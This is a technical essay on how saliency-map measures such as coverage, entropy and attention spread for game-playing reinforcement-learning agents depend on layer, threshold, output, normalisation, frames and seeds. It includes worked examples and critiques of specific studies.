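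Entropy grows with the number of cells, even if the picture stays the same. Enlarging map A to 64×64 pixels by copying each cell into a 16×16 block raises its entropy by ln 256, from 2.31 to 7.85 nats. Dividing by ln N only partly corrects for this, giving 0.83 for the small map and 0.94 for the large one. The effective number divided by N is more dependable because it is 63% for both maps. D also depends on resolution because it is measured in cells or pixels, but dividing it by the map's width removes that dependence.

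Similar entropies can correspond to noticeably different effective areas. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) measured the entropy of Grad-CAM maps for a network that identifies organs in CT scans. The mean entropy was 15.37 when their system gave one answer and 15.16 when it was unsure and listed several candidate organs. If the maps have the same 224×224 pixels as the network's input, the maximum entropy is 15.6 bits, or 10.8 nats, so these values must be in bits and correspond to effective areas of about 84% and 73% of the image.

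Pandev gives no unit for the entropy column. If that column did describe saliency maps, ICM's entropy of 4.91 would correspond to about 136 effective cells if measured in nats, but only about 30 if measured in bits.

The results also depend on whether a study averages the numbers from each map or averages the maps first. For example, an agent that tracks an enemy around a 4×4 grid for 16 frames might produce 16 maps, each with one bright cell in a different place. Each map has a coverage of 6.25% and an effective number of 1. But averaging the 16 maps and normalising the result gives every cell the same brightness, so the coverage is 100% and the effective number is 16. Trumpp and colleagues average the numbers, which seems right for a claim about how much an agent relies on at any one moment. Pandev's "attention diversity", which has no formula, could refer to either.

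### Different maps with the same numbers

Coverage and attention spread measure how much of a saliency map is bright, how evenly the brightness is distributed, or how far apart the bright parts are. They don't depend on what the bright parts show or how strongly those parts affect the agent's output, so maps that differ in important ways can have the same scores.

Coverage and entropy do not depend on where the cells are. Shuffling the 16 cells of map A would leave coverage at 25% and entropy at 2.31 nats. Two equally bright cells on an otherwise dark grid have an entropy of ln 2, or two effective cells, whether they are side by side or in opposite corners. D does differ between these cases, at 0.5 cells for the neighbours and 2.12 cells for the corners.

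On enlarged maps, coverage is slightly higher when the salient cells are clustered than when they are scattered, although its definition does not depend on their arrangement. For example, an 8×8 grid with four cells at 1.0 and the rest at 0 has a coverage of 6.25% at t = 0.5. After bilinear enlargement to 64×64 pixels, coverage is about 5.7% if the four cells form a block away from the edges but only 3.9% if they are scattered, because interpolation blends each isolated cell with zero-valued neighbours on all sides.

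Faint cells can make D less sensitive to the position of the bright ones, a weakness that the example with two cells doesn't show. Suppose the four bright cells of map A form a block in the middle of the grid. D is then 1.14, and nearly three quarters of the squared distance comes from the twelve faint cells around the edge. Moving the bright cells to the four corners raises D only to 1.91. If we leave out everything below the threshold of 0.5, the same move raises D from 0.70 to 2.10. Faint saliency over the whole frame is common, and for such maps it's probably better to compute D from the highlighted cells alone, although D then depends on the threshold as well.

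None of the three measures depends on what the bright area shows. A patch over a coin gets the same coverage, entropy and D as an equal patch over a cloud, since D measures distance from the map's own centre, not from any object. Telling these cases apart requires a labelled image. Hundal and colleagues use their object masks for this, comparing mean saliency inside the mask with mean saliency outside it.

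Octadion and colleagues' result shows how easy it is to claim too much from entropy alone. They conclude that when their system lists several organs, the network's attention is focused "on anatomically ambiguous regions". Entropy tended to fall as the number of organs listed rose (rank correlation −0.30 over 1,000 scans), which supports the claim that attention is more focused. They judged that the focus falls on ambiguous regions by looking at example maps, in which the saliency lies on organ boundaries.

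Normalisation removes information about how strongly an agent's score depends on the features. If two agents have the same feature maps, but the features affect the first agent's score for jumping ten times as much as the second's, then the first agent's gradients, weights and unnormalised map are all ten times larger. Dividing each map by its maximum cancels this difference. Entropy and D would be the same for both agents even without step 6, because they use only shares.

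The overall strength of a saliency map can be informative, but normalisation removes it. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a method could point to the object for each of a classifier's top five guesses, or reject the guess if the object wasn't in the picture. They rejected a guess when the largest value in the unnormalised map fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right in 70.6% of cases, against 60.3% for a rival method. This test would be impossible after normalisation, because every map that isn't all zeros would have a maximum of 1. Normalisation also stretches tiny gradients to the full range, so an agent that runs right almost regardless of what is on the screen can get an ordinary-looking map with an ordinary coverage figure.

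Leaving out the normalisation wouldn't make agents comparable either. A DQN agent's Q-values grow with the size of the game's rewards, whereas a PPO agent's action scores have no fixed scale, so a threshold of 0.5 on the unnormalised maps would mean something different for each agent.

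## How much do the numbers depend on the layer, the threshold and the output?

Changing the layer, threshold or output can reverse the ranking of two agents, as small made-up maps show. How often this happens with trained agents is unknown, because neither of the two studies that compare agents by coverage reports it at more than one threshold.

### Layers and grids

Grad-CAM gives one value per cell of the chosen layer, so the choice of layer fixes the grid before the agent has played a single frame. If a layer's filters are k cells wide and move s cells at a time, an input n cells wide gives an output of (n − k)/s + 1 cells per side, rounded down. The usual DQN network has three convolutional layers with k = 8, 4 and 3 and s = 4, 2 and 1. For a 64×64 frame, the three grids are therefore:

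- (64 − 8)/4 + 1 = 15 cells per side
- (15 − 4)/2 + 1 = 6.5, so 6 cells per side
- (6 − 3)/1 + 1 = 4 cells per side

A cell's receptive field starts at one pixel, and each layer widens it by (k − 1) times the product of all earlier step sizes, where k is the width of the layer's filter. In the DQN network this gives 1 + 7 × 1 = 8 pixels, then 8 + 3 × 4 = 20, then 20 + 2 × 8 = 36. Trumpp and colleagues apply the same rule to Impala, which has three stages that each halve the width of the feature maps, and get 141 pixels for a cell in the last layer.

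| Layer | Grid for a 64×64 frame | One cell, in points of coverage | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, first | 15×15 | 0.44 | 8×8 | 1.6% |
| DQN, second | 6×6 | 2.8 | 20×20 | 10% |
| DQN, third | 4×4 | 6.25 | 36×36 | 32% |
| Impala, end of stage 1 | 32×32 | 0.1 | 21×21 | 11% |
| Impala, end of stage 2 | 16×16 | 0.4 | 61×61 | 91% |
| Impala, end of stage 3 | 8×8 | 1.6 | 141×141 | all of it |

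The 1.5-point gap between RND and PPO in Pandev's table is about one cell on Impala's last grid, but only a quarter of a cell on DQN's 4×4 grid. A gap smaller than one cell can still be meaningful, because an average over many frames can take any value. On DQN's grid, it would mean that one agent's map had one more bright cell in roughly every fourth frame. Enlarging the map to 64×64 pixels smooths the steps between cells but adds no detail.

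If two agents have different networks, it's hard to say which layers correspond. The last layer is a 4×4 grid in one network and an 8×8 grid in the other. DQN's first layer has nearly the same grid size as the end of Impala's second stage, but their receptive fields are 8 and 61 pixels wide, respectively. The cleanest solution is to train all the agents with the same convolutional layers. If that isn't possible, one can compute gradients with respect to the input pixels, as Trumpp and colleagues do, so that every network has the same grid.

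Even within one network, coverage at one layer can't be converted into coverage at another. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) note in *Region-CAM* that maps from the last layer of an image classifier are coarse and often miss the edges of objects, while maps from earlier layers add both fine detail and noise. Finer detail could lower an agent's coverage, because the map can follow the outline of a saw instead of filling a large square around it, but noise could raise it. Which effect is larger may differ between agents.

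### What a bright cell depends on

In the enlarged map, a cell from DQN's last layer fills a patch of about 16×16 pixels, but its activation depends on a patch of 36×36. These larger patches start only 8 pixels apart, so all 16 of them include the same 12×12 square near the middle of the frame. CoinRun's view keeps the character in the middle of the frame, so the character can affect every cell. If a filter responds to the character near the lower right edge of its patch, the map could highlight the top left corner of the screen, which may show only sky.

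The agent may therefore use pixels outside the highlighted area. If only the four corner cells are bright, coverage is 25%, but their receptive fields together include 60×60 pixels, or 88% of the frame. In Impala's last layer, each cell's receptive field contains the whole 64×64 frame, so a map with a single bright cell and a coverage of 1.6% could reflect any pixel on the screen. These are upper limits, because a trained network may ignore most of a receptive field. Pixels in the middle usually matter more than those at the edge because they can influence the cell along many more paths. Coverage doesn't measure how much of the receptive field matters.

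The enlarged map can also highlight pixels that have no influence at all. Because the second DQN layer rounds 6.5 down to 6, the last four rows and columns of a 64×64 frame never reach the third layer. They make up 12% of the frame, and a bright cell at the right-hand edge of the map will still colour some of them in. (The problem doesn't arise with 84×84 frames, the usual size for Atari games, because there the divisions come out even.)

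Attention spread has a related problem if a study measures it by distance. The centres of neighbouring DQN patches are 8 pixels apart, but the enlarged map draws their cells 16 pixels apart, so D is about twice as large as it would be with the true centres. Impala pads the edges of its feature maps, which keeps both distances at 8 pixels. A DQN agent could therefore appear to have much wider attention than a PPO agent with an Impala network just because the software stretches their maps differently.

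### Thresholds

The two example maps from the previous section show how the choice of threshold can affect coverage. Map A has one cell at 1.0, three at 0.6 and twelve at 0.1, and map B has two at 1.0, six at 0.3 and eight at 0.

| Threshold | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Wider map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.25% | 12.5% | B |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | A |
| 0.2 | 25% | 50% | B |
| 0.05 | 100% | 50% | A |

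The order reverses twice as the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and once more if it rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Real maps have more varied values, so their coverage changes more smoothly with the threshold, but the order of two agents can still reverse.

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to average coverage over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A cell with the value M exceeds every threshold below M, so it counts as highlighted over a share M of the range. Averaging over the N cells gives

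∫₀¹ C(t) dt = (1/N) Σ M(i, j),

which is just the mean value of the normalised map: 0.25 for map A and 0.24 for map B. It follows that if two maps have the same mean, neither can have the higher coverage at every threshold. Their curves have to cross somewhere unless they are identical. The choice of threshold is therefore most likely to decide the order when two agents are close.

The average still depends on the brightest cell, because normalisation divides everything by it. If the raw saliency of map A's brightest cell doubles and the other 15 cells don't change, the normalised map has one cell at 1.0, three at 0.3 and twelve at 0.05. Its mean falls from 0.25 to 0.16, well below map B's, and its coverage at 0.5 falls from 25% to 6.25%. Subtracting the minimum before dividing also lowers the original map A's mean, to 0.17. Clipping at the 99th percentile, as Trumpp and colleagues do, is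 a sensible way to limit this dependence in pixel maps, but it hardly helps on a 16-cell grid, where the top 1% is less than one cell.

Setting the threshold at the same percentile of each map gives every agent the same coverage, so coverage can't be used to rank them. A researcher could instead set one threshold from the pooled maps of all the agents. Coverage could then differ between agents, but each agent's coverage would depend on which other agents were in the study.

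### A precedent from object localisation

Computer vision researchers had the same trouble with thresholds in weakly supervised object localisation, where a classifier trained only on labels such as "duck" must also show where the duck is in the photograph. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which works on networks that average their final feature maps. The researcher normalises the map, applies a threshold and draws a box around what remains. CAM maps tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the duck's face, so from 2017 onwards researchers developed several methods to widen the highlighted area. Reported accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, a large general collection.

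In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) checked whether the maps themselves had improved. They compared CAM with five later methods on three network architectures and three image collections, trying 30 random training settings for each combination. They chose every method's settings using the same small set of images with known object positions. They scored each method's boxes at its own best threshold rather than one fixed in advance. Where they had exact outlines of the objects, they scored over all thresholds instead. The best of the five later methods beat CAM by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

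CAM set the threshold at 20% of the maximum, one of its successors used 15%, and others copied CAM or searched for a good value. Choe and colleagues found that the best thresholds were "vastly different across data and architectures", which they show in graphs without a numerical range. Two of the newer methods spread the saliency from the duck's face over its body. At a fixed threshold this can produce a larger and seemingly better box, but when each method used its best threshold, the boxes were about equally good. Fixed thresholds were only one of several reasons why the published gains disappeared. The earlier studies also differed in their training settings and in how much position data they used for tuning, and the re-evaluation doesn't separate these effects.

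The ranking of methods also depended on how the maps were normalised. In an extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), all five newer methods scored below CAM on average when the team subtracted each map's minimum before dividing by the maximum. CutMix came closest, 0.5 points behind, but it moved 0.2 points ahead of CAM when the team only divided by the maximum. Choosing the best threshold didn't prevent this, because one threshold applies to all the images and the difference between the two normalisations varies from image to image. Reading a paper may not be enough to find out how its maps were normalised. CutMix's paper describes dividing by the maximum, but its code also subtracts the minimum.

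Cai and Abhayaratne combine gradients from several layers and average them over regions with similar features, so that the highlighted area fills more of the object. On one standard dataset, the overlap between the resulting regions and the true outlines was 60.1%, compared with 46.5% for CAM. For localisation, they report the share of images in which both the class and the box are right. Choe and colleagues had already advised against this measure because it mixes classification with localisation.

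In this field, researchers can find the best threshold for each method because a photograph of a duck, for example, has a correct bounding box. They can't tune a threshold this way for a CoinRun agent, because nobody knows its correct coverage. But the same problem can still affect agents. If one agent's maps are flatter than another's, a fixed threshold can turn that difference into a difference in area.

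### Which output to explain

A comparison between DQN and PPO should use saliency maps for outputs that have the same role in both agents. DQN uses its Q-values both to choose actions and to estimate reward, so the Q-value of the chosen action is more like PPO's value output than its policy output.

Suppose an agent can only run or jump, and the frame contains a coin and a saw. The coin raises the expected reward by 2 whichever action the agent takes. The saw adds 1 to the expected reward for jumping and takes 1 away from running. A DQN agent jumps, and a PPO agent jumps with a probability of 0.9. If the PPO agent's value output is the average of the two expected rewards, weighted by the probabilities, the saw contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to it. Dividing each map by its maximum gives these values:

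| Output | Coin | Saw | Cells above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN: Q-value of jumping | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| PPO: value estimate | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| PPO: log-probability of jumping | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| DQN: Q-value of jumping minus Q-value of running | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The two agents respond to the same objects in the same way. But the map for DQN's Q-value has twice the coverage of the map for PPO's log-probability, so someone comparing them might conclude that DQN attends to more of the screen. The difference disappears if both maps explain the expected reward, or if both explain the preference for one action over the other. With more than two actions, the natural counterpart to PPO's log-probability is the Q-value of the chosen action minus the average Q-value of all actions.

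PPO's raw action score is a poor choice for this comparison because it includes effects that all the actions share. These effects don't change what the agent does, so training does little to constrain them.

The choice of output also matters in practice. In Starpilot, Trumpp and colleagues found that value maps were broad and that the Impoola agent's policy maps were much narrower than its value maps. Since a Q-value map resembles a value map, a DQN agent's map should look wide beside a PPO agent's policy map. But DQN has the lowest coverage in Pandev's table, which suggests either that Pandev used a different pair of outputs or that something else outweighed the effect.

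### Which saliency method to use

The saliency method also affects how many pixels pass a threshold. In their extended study, Choe and colleagues describe gradient maps as noisier and more sharply peaked than CAM maps, and they blurred the gradient maps heavily before using them to locate objects. In a sharply peaked map, few pixels exceed a given fraction of the maximum, and blurring spreads the saliency over more pixels. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore not comparable across methods, and researchers who smooth their maps need to report how much they smoothed them.

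One might hope that the methods at least agree on the direction of a difference, so that if one finds wider or better-placed saliency in one part of a network than in another, the rest do too. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, show that this can fail. RhythmFormer is a transformer that estimates a person's heart rate from a video of their face, using tiny changes in skin colour. Each of its six self-attention layers works in two stages. The first scores regions on a coarse 4×4 grid and keeps the top 40 of several hundred candidates across the clip, and the second computes finer weights on an 8×8 grid for the regions that remain. Chen and Nordling measured what share of each map's saliency fell on skin, and compared the two stages using three ways of turning self-attention weights into a map:

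| Method | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, layer by layer | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Rollout, which multiplies the weights through all layers | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Flow, which treats the weights as capacities of pipes between layers | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The figures are medians over 141 clips. The second stage is more focused on skin when measured by the raw weights, but less focused when measured by the other two methods. All three differences are statistically significant. Chen and Nordling traced the rollout result to indirect routes through other layers. The second stage sets many connections between regions to zero, but rollout also counts these indirect routes, which restored every missing connection. About 48% of the saliency that rollout passed between different regions ran along connections that at least one layer had set to zero.

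Chen and Nordling tested faithfulness by masking parts of the video and checking whether the parts with more saliency affected the prediction more. The three methods scored 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, so this test didn't settle which method to believe either.

The result is only indirectly relevant to game-playing agents. It comes from one network and one dataset with 12 test subjects, and it compares two stages inside the same layers rather than two layers. The stages also have different grids, which may account for part of the difference. The share of saliency on skin measures location and uses no threshold, whereas coverage measures area. Still, researchers would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same trained network, depending on which reasonable method they picked.

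### What a study should report

For someone else to recompute a coverage figure from the trained agents and the recorded frames, a study has to state:

- the network, the layer and the size of its grid
- the saliency method, including any smoothing and what happens to negative values
- the output, and for a policy output or Q-value, which action
- the normalisation, and whether it applies to each frame separately
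- the threshold, and whether the study applied it before or after enlarging the map
- whether the study averaged the maps or the figures from each map

Attention spread needs the same details plus its formula, with the unit for entropy or distance.

The study should choose its main settings before anyone looks at the ranking, and then vary them. A reasonable sweep would compute Grad-CAM maps from three layers and one set of pixel-gradient maps, each for two outputs: the preference for the chosen action and the expected reward. That makes eight sets of maps per agent. Two normalisations and 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, turn these into 304 coverage figures. The thresholds and normalisations cost almost nothing, because they reuse the same maps, and the sweep involves no new training. (Choe and colleagues, who had to train their networks again for every setting, spent about 9,000 hours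 of computing time on graphics processors.)

Plotting each agent's coverage against the threshold would show which agents' order depends on the threshold. If one agent's curve lies above another's throughout, no choice of threshold can reverse their order. Kendall's tau can compare whole rankings. It is the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Choe and colleagues used it to check whether rankings of training settings carried over from one set of images to another, and they considered a ranking fairly well preserved if tau was above 0.7. Five agents form ten pairs, so one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.8 and two give 0.6.

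The sweep is useful for finding pairs of agents whose order changes within the range of settings a careful researcher might have chosen. A study should report those agents as tied. The 304 settings should not be counted as independent, equally good tests, because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same answer and some settings are less sensible than others. For example, a threshold of 0.95 mostly counts the cells that tie with the maximum.

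## Could the difference come from the frames, the seeds or the agents' skill?

Even if two agents keep the same order at every threshold, the gap between them may come from the scenes they played through, a lucky training run or a difference in skill. Researchers can control for the scenes by choosing frames more carefully, and for luck by training more agents. Skill is harder to separate out because it changes along with nearly everything else.

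### Different play, different frames

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so a CoinRun agent that dies at the first saw never sees what lies beyond it. A curiosity bonus, by design, widens the differences between what agents see. If each agent's coverage is averaged over its own play, the result depends on the mix of scenes it encounters as well as on its network.

Suppose two agents have identical networks, whose maps cover 40% of the frame in crowded scenes and 25% in open ones. They play different levels, so one spends 80% of its time in crowded scenes and the other only 30%. Their average coverage is then:

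- 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 25% = 37%
- 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 25% = 29.5%

The gap is 7.5 points, although the networks are the same. The top and bottom agents in Pandev's table are 9.5 points apart, so different frames alone could produce a gap of roughly that size. The example doesn't show that they did, because its numbers are made up and Pandev doesn't specify which frames the coverage figures come from.

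The Starpilot comparison has a similar problem. Trumpp and colleagues average over every frame of five episodes, and a better agent survives longer, so its average includes more frames from late in a level.

An average over the agent's own play is still the right number for someone who wants to know how much of the screen will be highlighted while they watch the agent, but it isn't a property of the network alone.

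### Which frames to use

The simplest remedy is to compute every agent's maps on one shared set of frames. In the example, both agents would then get the same coverage, as they should. The main drawback is that some frames may be unfamiliar to one of the agents. If an agent has never got past the first saw, training has done little to shape its outputs for later scenes, so its maps there may show little about how it normally plays. Drawing equal numbers of frames from each agent's play spreads this problem across the agents, but adding a sixth agent then changes the set and every agent's coverage.

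Beylier and colleagues used a fixed set of frames and checked in Breakout whether this affected their results. The overall patterns were similar with fresh frames, but for DQN and a related algorithm, attention to the ball and the bricks differed at some points in training. This may be partly because the fixed frames came from agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, and were unfamiliar to the agents being tested. The study measured attention to particular objects, and coverage could be more or less sensitive to the choice of frames.

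Another option is to let each agent play and then match the frames by scene type. A researcher sorts the frames into crowded and open scenes, computes coverage for each type, and gives the types the same weights for every agent. With equal weights, both agents in the example score 32.5%. This method measures each agent on frames from its own play, but someone has to define the scene types and label the frames. Scenes labeled "crowded" may also differ between agents, if one agent's are full of saws and the other's are full of crates. And if an agent never reaches some type of scene, it can't be compared with the others on that type.

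The most informative option is to score both agents on both sets of frames. Here is a made-up result for two agents that do have different networks:

| | Frames from A's play | Frames from B's play |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 37% | 31% |
| Agent B | 34% | 28% |

The agents are 9 points apart (37% against 28%) on their own frames but only 3 points apart on the same frames, whichever set we use, so the other 6 points come from the scenes. The table would also show whether A's maps are wider on one set and B's on the other, which we could miss with a single shared set. If so, neither agent has wider maps in general. Comparing five agents this way takes 25 sets of maps instead of five, but no new training, so it adds fairly little compute.

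### Why more frames don't replace more agents

With the frames settled, we can easily measure one trained agent's coverage precisely by adding more frames. That is enough to compare two particular agents, such as two candidates for the same job. But Pandev's conclusion is about curiosity, and a claim about a training method concerns all the agents the method could have produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls results from a single seed "an anecdote".

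Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula for how the different sources of variation add up. A simplified version for coverage, with n trained agents and m frames from each, is

variance of the mean = σ²(agents)/n + σ²(frames)/(n·m).

Here σ(agents) is the standard deviation between agents that differ only in their seed, and σ(frames) is the standard deviation between frames for one agent. More frames shrink only the second term. Suppose σ(agents) is 3 points and σ(frames) is 10. One agent with 10,000 frames gives a standard error of √(9 + 0.01), or 3.0 points. Five agents with 100 frames each give √(1.8 + 0.2), or 1.4 points, from a twentieth as many frames. With these numbers, two agents trained by the same method would differ by more than 3 points almost half the time. The formula treats frames as independent, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 10,000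 of them carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent frames.

Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network, with 30 seeds each, on a small grid-world task in which agents have to find and pick up a red ball, and measured how much their success rates varied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points, a researcher would need 3 seeds per network. A 10-point difference would take 11 seeds and a 5-point difference 43. Testing each trained agent three times instead of once only reduces the 43 to 36, because most of the variation is between agents. Coverage may vary more or less than success does, and a small pilot would be enough to estimate roughly how much it varies.

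The number of levels also matters. If a study uses ten CoinRun levels, as Pandev's does, more seeds make the result more certain for those ten levels but not for CoinRun in general. In the grid world, Reveron-Fonseca found that 64 test maps were too few to estimate one network's success rate on new maps to within 5 percentage points, no matter how many seeds were trained.

### Putting an interval on a difference

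The usual reference for the statistics is Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of these runs to measure how much the results varied. Papers at the time mostly used three to five runs, and they found that the differences reported in those papers could easily be due to chance. They recommend treating each run as one data point, reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and computing an interval for the difference itself when two algorithms' intervals overlap. Fixing the seeds in advance doesn't show whether the result would hold with other seeds.

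For coverage, this means first averaging over the shared frames to get one number per trained agent. Suppose five agents trained with algorithm A have coverage of 31, 34, 36, 39 and 40%, and five trained with B have 27, 29, 33, 35 and 36%. The means are 36% and 32%, a difference of 4 points. The sample variances are 13.5 and 15, which gives a standard error of √(13.5/5 + 15/5) = 2.4 points. With five agents per group, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the difference, from −1.5 to 9.5 points. A's true mean coverage could therefore be well above B's or slightly below it. With this much variation, it would take about 15 agents per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

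This calculation assumes that coverage is roughly normally distributed across seeds. The common alternative, the bootstrap, draws five agents at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the bootstrap often handles skewed data better. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that it is less useful for a single game with few runs, and that with three runs the intervals are too narrow. They avoid this problem by pooling many games, which a study of CoinRun alone can't do.

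Trumpp and colleagues follow the 2021 recommendations for their game scores, with five seeds per game. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and pairs them, so that run 7 of every variant, for example, starts from the same random state. It then bootstraps the 50 differences. Pairing narrows the interval if a shared seed makes two runs turn out alike, but that seems unlikely for a DQN agent and a PPO agent with different networks.

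In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested how many seeds they needed for eight simulated robot tasks. The interval around the mean averaged ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and they chose to use ten. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three agents is therefore only weak evidence that the seed makes little difference.

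Even a good interval on the mean doesn't show how much individual agents differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed and most of the rest did well, so hardly any agent was near the mean. Coverage might split in the same way if some CoinRun agents learn to watch for saws and others just run and jump. Every agent's value is therefore worth printing, which takes one line per algorithm. One can also report how often a randomly chosen agent from A has higher coverage than one from B. In the example, A's agent has higher coverage in 19 of the 25 pairs, and one pair is tied.

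Five algorithms form ten pairs, so at least one 95% interval could easily exclude zero by chance. The simplest correction is to use 99.5% intervals. Pandev's agents each took 8 to 9 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, so training ten seeds of each algorithm on that card would take about 18 days.

### Skill, network, algorithm and bonus

Running more seeds can show that a difference is real without showing what caused it. In the grid-world study, an agent with a memory (an LSTM network) had a success rate 25 percentage points higher than one without, and it was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. The advantage could have come from remembering what it had seen, from the LSTM network being about four times as large, or from its ability to count steps, which mattered because the reward shrank over time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the small memory-free network the time as an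 extra input, its success rate on new maps rose from 61.9% to 90.7%, against 95.0% for the LSTM. Most of the apparent benefit of memory therefore came from knowing how much time had passed.

Pandev's five agents differ in learning algorithm, network, exploration bonus and skill. The best case for the comparison is that ICM and RND both use PPO, which the preprint leaves unclear. Some pairs would then differ in only one intended way:

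| Pair | Intended difference | Gap in coverage | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DQN | algorithm | 3.4 points | skill, the output explained |
| RND and PPO | bonus | 1.5 points | skill, frames |
| ICM and PPO | bonus | 6.1 points | skill, frames |
| Transformer-RND and RND | self-attention layers | 2.2 points | skill, frames, training settings |

Skill appears in every row. It could explain part of any of these gaps, but it can't be the whole explanation, since PPO was among the best players and came fourth in coverage. For example, DQN's reward stayed low and flat, so its narrow maps may be typical of any agent that has barely learned the game. Comparing DQN with an early PPO checkpoint that earns the same reward would test this.

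Matching agents by skill has drawbacks too. The slower learner will have had more training by the time it reaches the chosen score, and some agents never reach it. If curiosity widens the maps by making the agent better, matching on skill also hides a real effect of curiosity. A researcher could report both comparisons, and also check whether the better players among ten PPO agents have wider maps, since those agents share an algorithm and a network, and none receives a curiosity bonus.

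The studies with tighter controls separate some of these factors. Trumpp and colleagues keep the algorithm fixed and change the encoder, but the better encoder also produces the better player. Beylier and colleagues use the same convolutional network for four algorithms and train ten agents per algorithm. The agents distribute their attention over objects differently even when their scores are similar, which suggests that the algorithm affects attention independently of skill.

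An algorithm's settings can change where its agents attend, though. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and in Breakout, increasing only the buffer size raised the share of attention on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. This result comes from three agents per buffer size, but the effect is large. A difference between DQN and PPO may therefore hold only for the DQN buffer size tested.

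The thorough solution is to train every combination. Two algorithms, two networks and three bonus conditions (none, ICM and RND) make 12 combinations, or 120 agents with ten seeds each. At Pandev's speed, that would take about six weeks on one GPU. Changing one thing at a time from a PPO baseline needs fewer agents, but it misses interactions, such as a bonus that widens one network's maps but not the other's.

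### When two columns agree

Coverage and the entropy column rank Pandev's five agents in the same order. Five agents can be ordered in 120 ways, so if the columns were independent, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. This is good evidence that the columns are related, but it doesn't confirm either as a measure of interpretability, because a shared cause would produce the same agreement, as age does for schoolchildren's shoe size and reading ability.

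Where the agents went could affect both entropy and coverage, since the entropy column most likely measures how varied their paths were. If a curiosity bonus sends an agent to more varied places, and those places happen to be more crowded, coverage measured on frames from its own play also rises.

The agreement is also less striking once we allow for the bonus. All three curious agents rank above the other two in both columns. If the bonus explains that split, only the order within each group is left to match. Three agents can be ordered in 6 ways and two agents in 2, so the orders would match by chance 1 time in 12. If DQN comes last because it hardly learned to play, that chance rises to 1 in 6.

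The two clustering columns add little to the entropy column because all three come from the same autoencoder. A third clustering score, which the table leaves out, doesn't fit the pattern because Transformer-RND scores highest on it, ahead of ICM.

Computing coverage on the same frames for every agent would prevent the choice of frames from creating the agreement between coverage and path entropy. Training several agents per algorithm would allow a stricter test of whether the two still rise together among agents that all have the same curiosity bonus, or all have none. If they did, the link would be more than a side effect of curiosity. Even then, coverage measures how much of the screen is highlighted and path entropy measures how widely an agent roams, not how well anyone understands the agent.

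## Does the highlighted area show what the agent uses?

For coverage to measure how much of the screen an agent relies on, the highlighted pixels must be the ones that affect its output. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this, because one of its steps can highlight a region that lowers the score being explained. The size of the error depends on the agent's network, so two agents that rely on equally large areas could get different coverage.

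### What averaging the gradients does

A network might have a single feature map of two cells, with an activation of 2 in the left cell and 1 in the right. The next layer multiplies these by weights of 3 and −1 and adds the results to get the score for jumping. The left cell contributes 6 and the right cell −1, so the score is 5.

The weights are also the gradients. Grad-CAM averages them over the feature map, which gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and multiplies both activations by that average.

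| | Left cell | Right cell | Coverage at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 6 | −1 | 50% |
| Grad-CAM value | 2 | 1 | 100% |

After normalisation, the right cell is half as bright as the left one, although it lowers the score for jumping. The error can also make the highlighted area too small. With weights of 1 and −3, the average is −1, so Grad-CAM sets both cells to zero, even though the left cell adds 2 to the score.

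In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace the problem to the averaging step and remove that step. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over the feature maps, which gives 6 and −1 in the example. They prove that if a network has just one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, HiResCAM at that convolutional layer shows exactly what each cell contributes to the score.

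To compare the two methods in practice, they trained image classifiers of this type and showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, each pair explaining the same output for the same image. For 16 of the 20 kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger. With dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's 71% of the time and HiResCAM's 14%, but with potted plants they chose HiResCAM's 68% of the time and Grad-CAM's 22%. The workers judged size by eye, so these figures don't translate into points of coverage, but they suggest that subtracting a fixed amount would not correct Grad-CAM's coverage.

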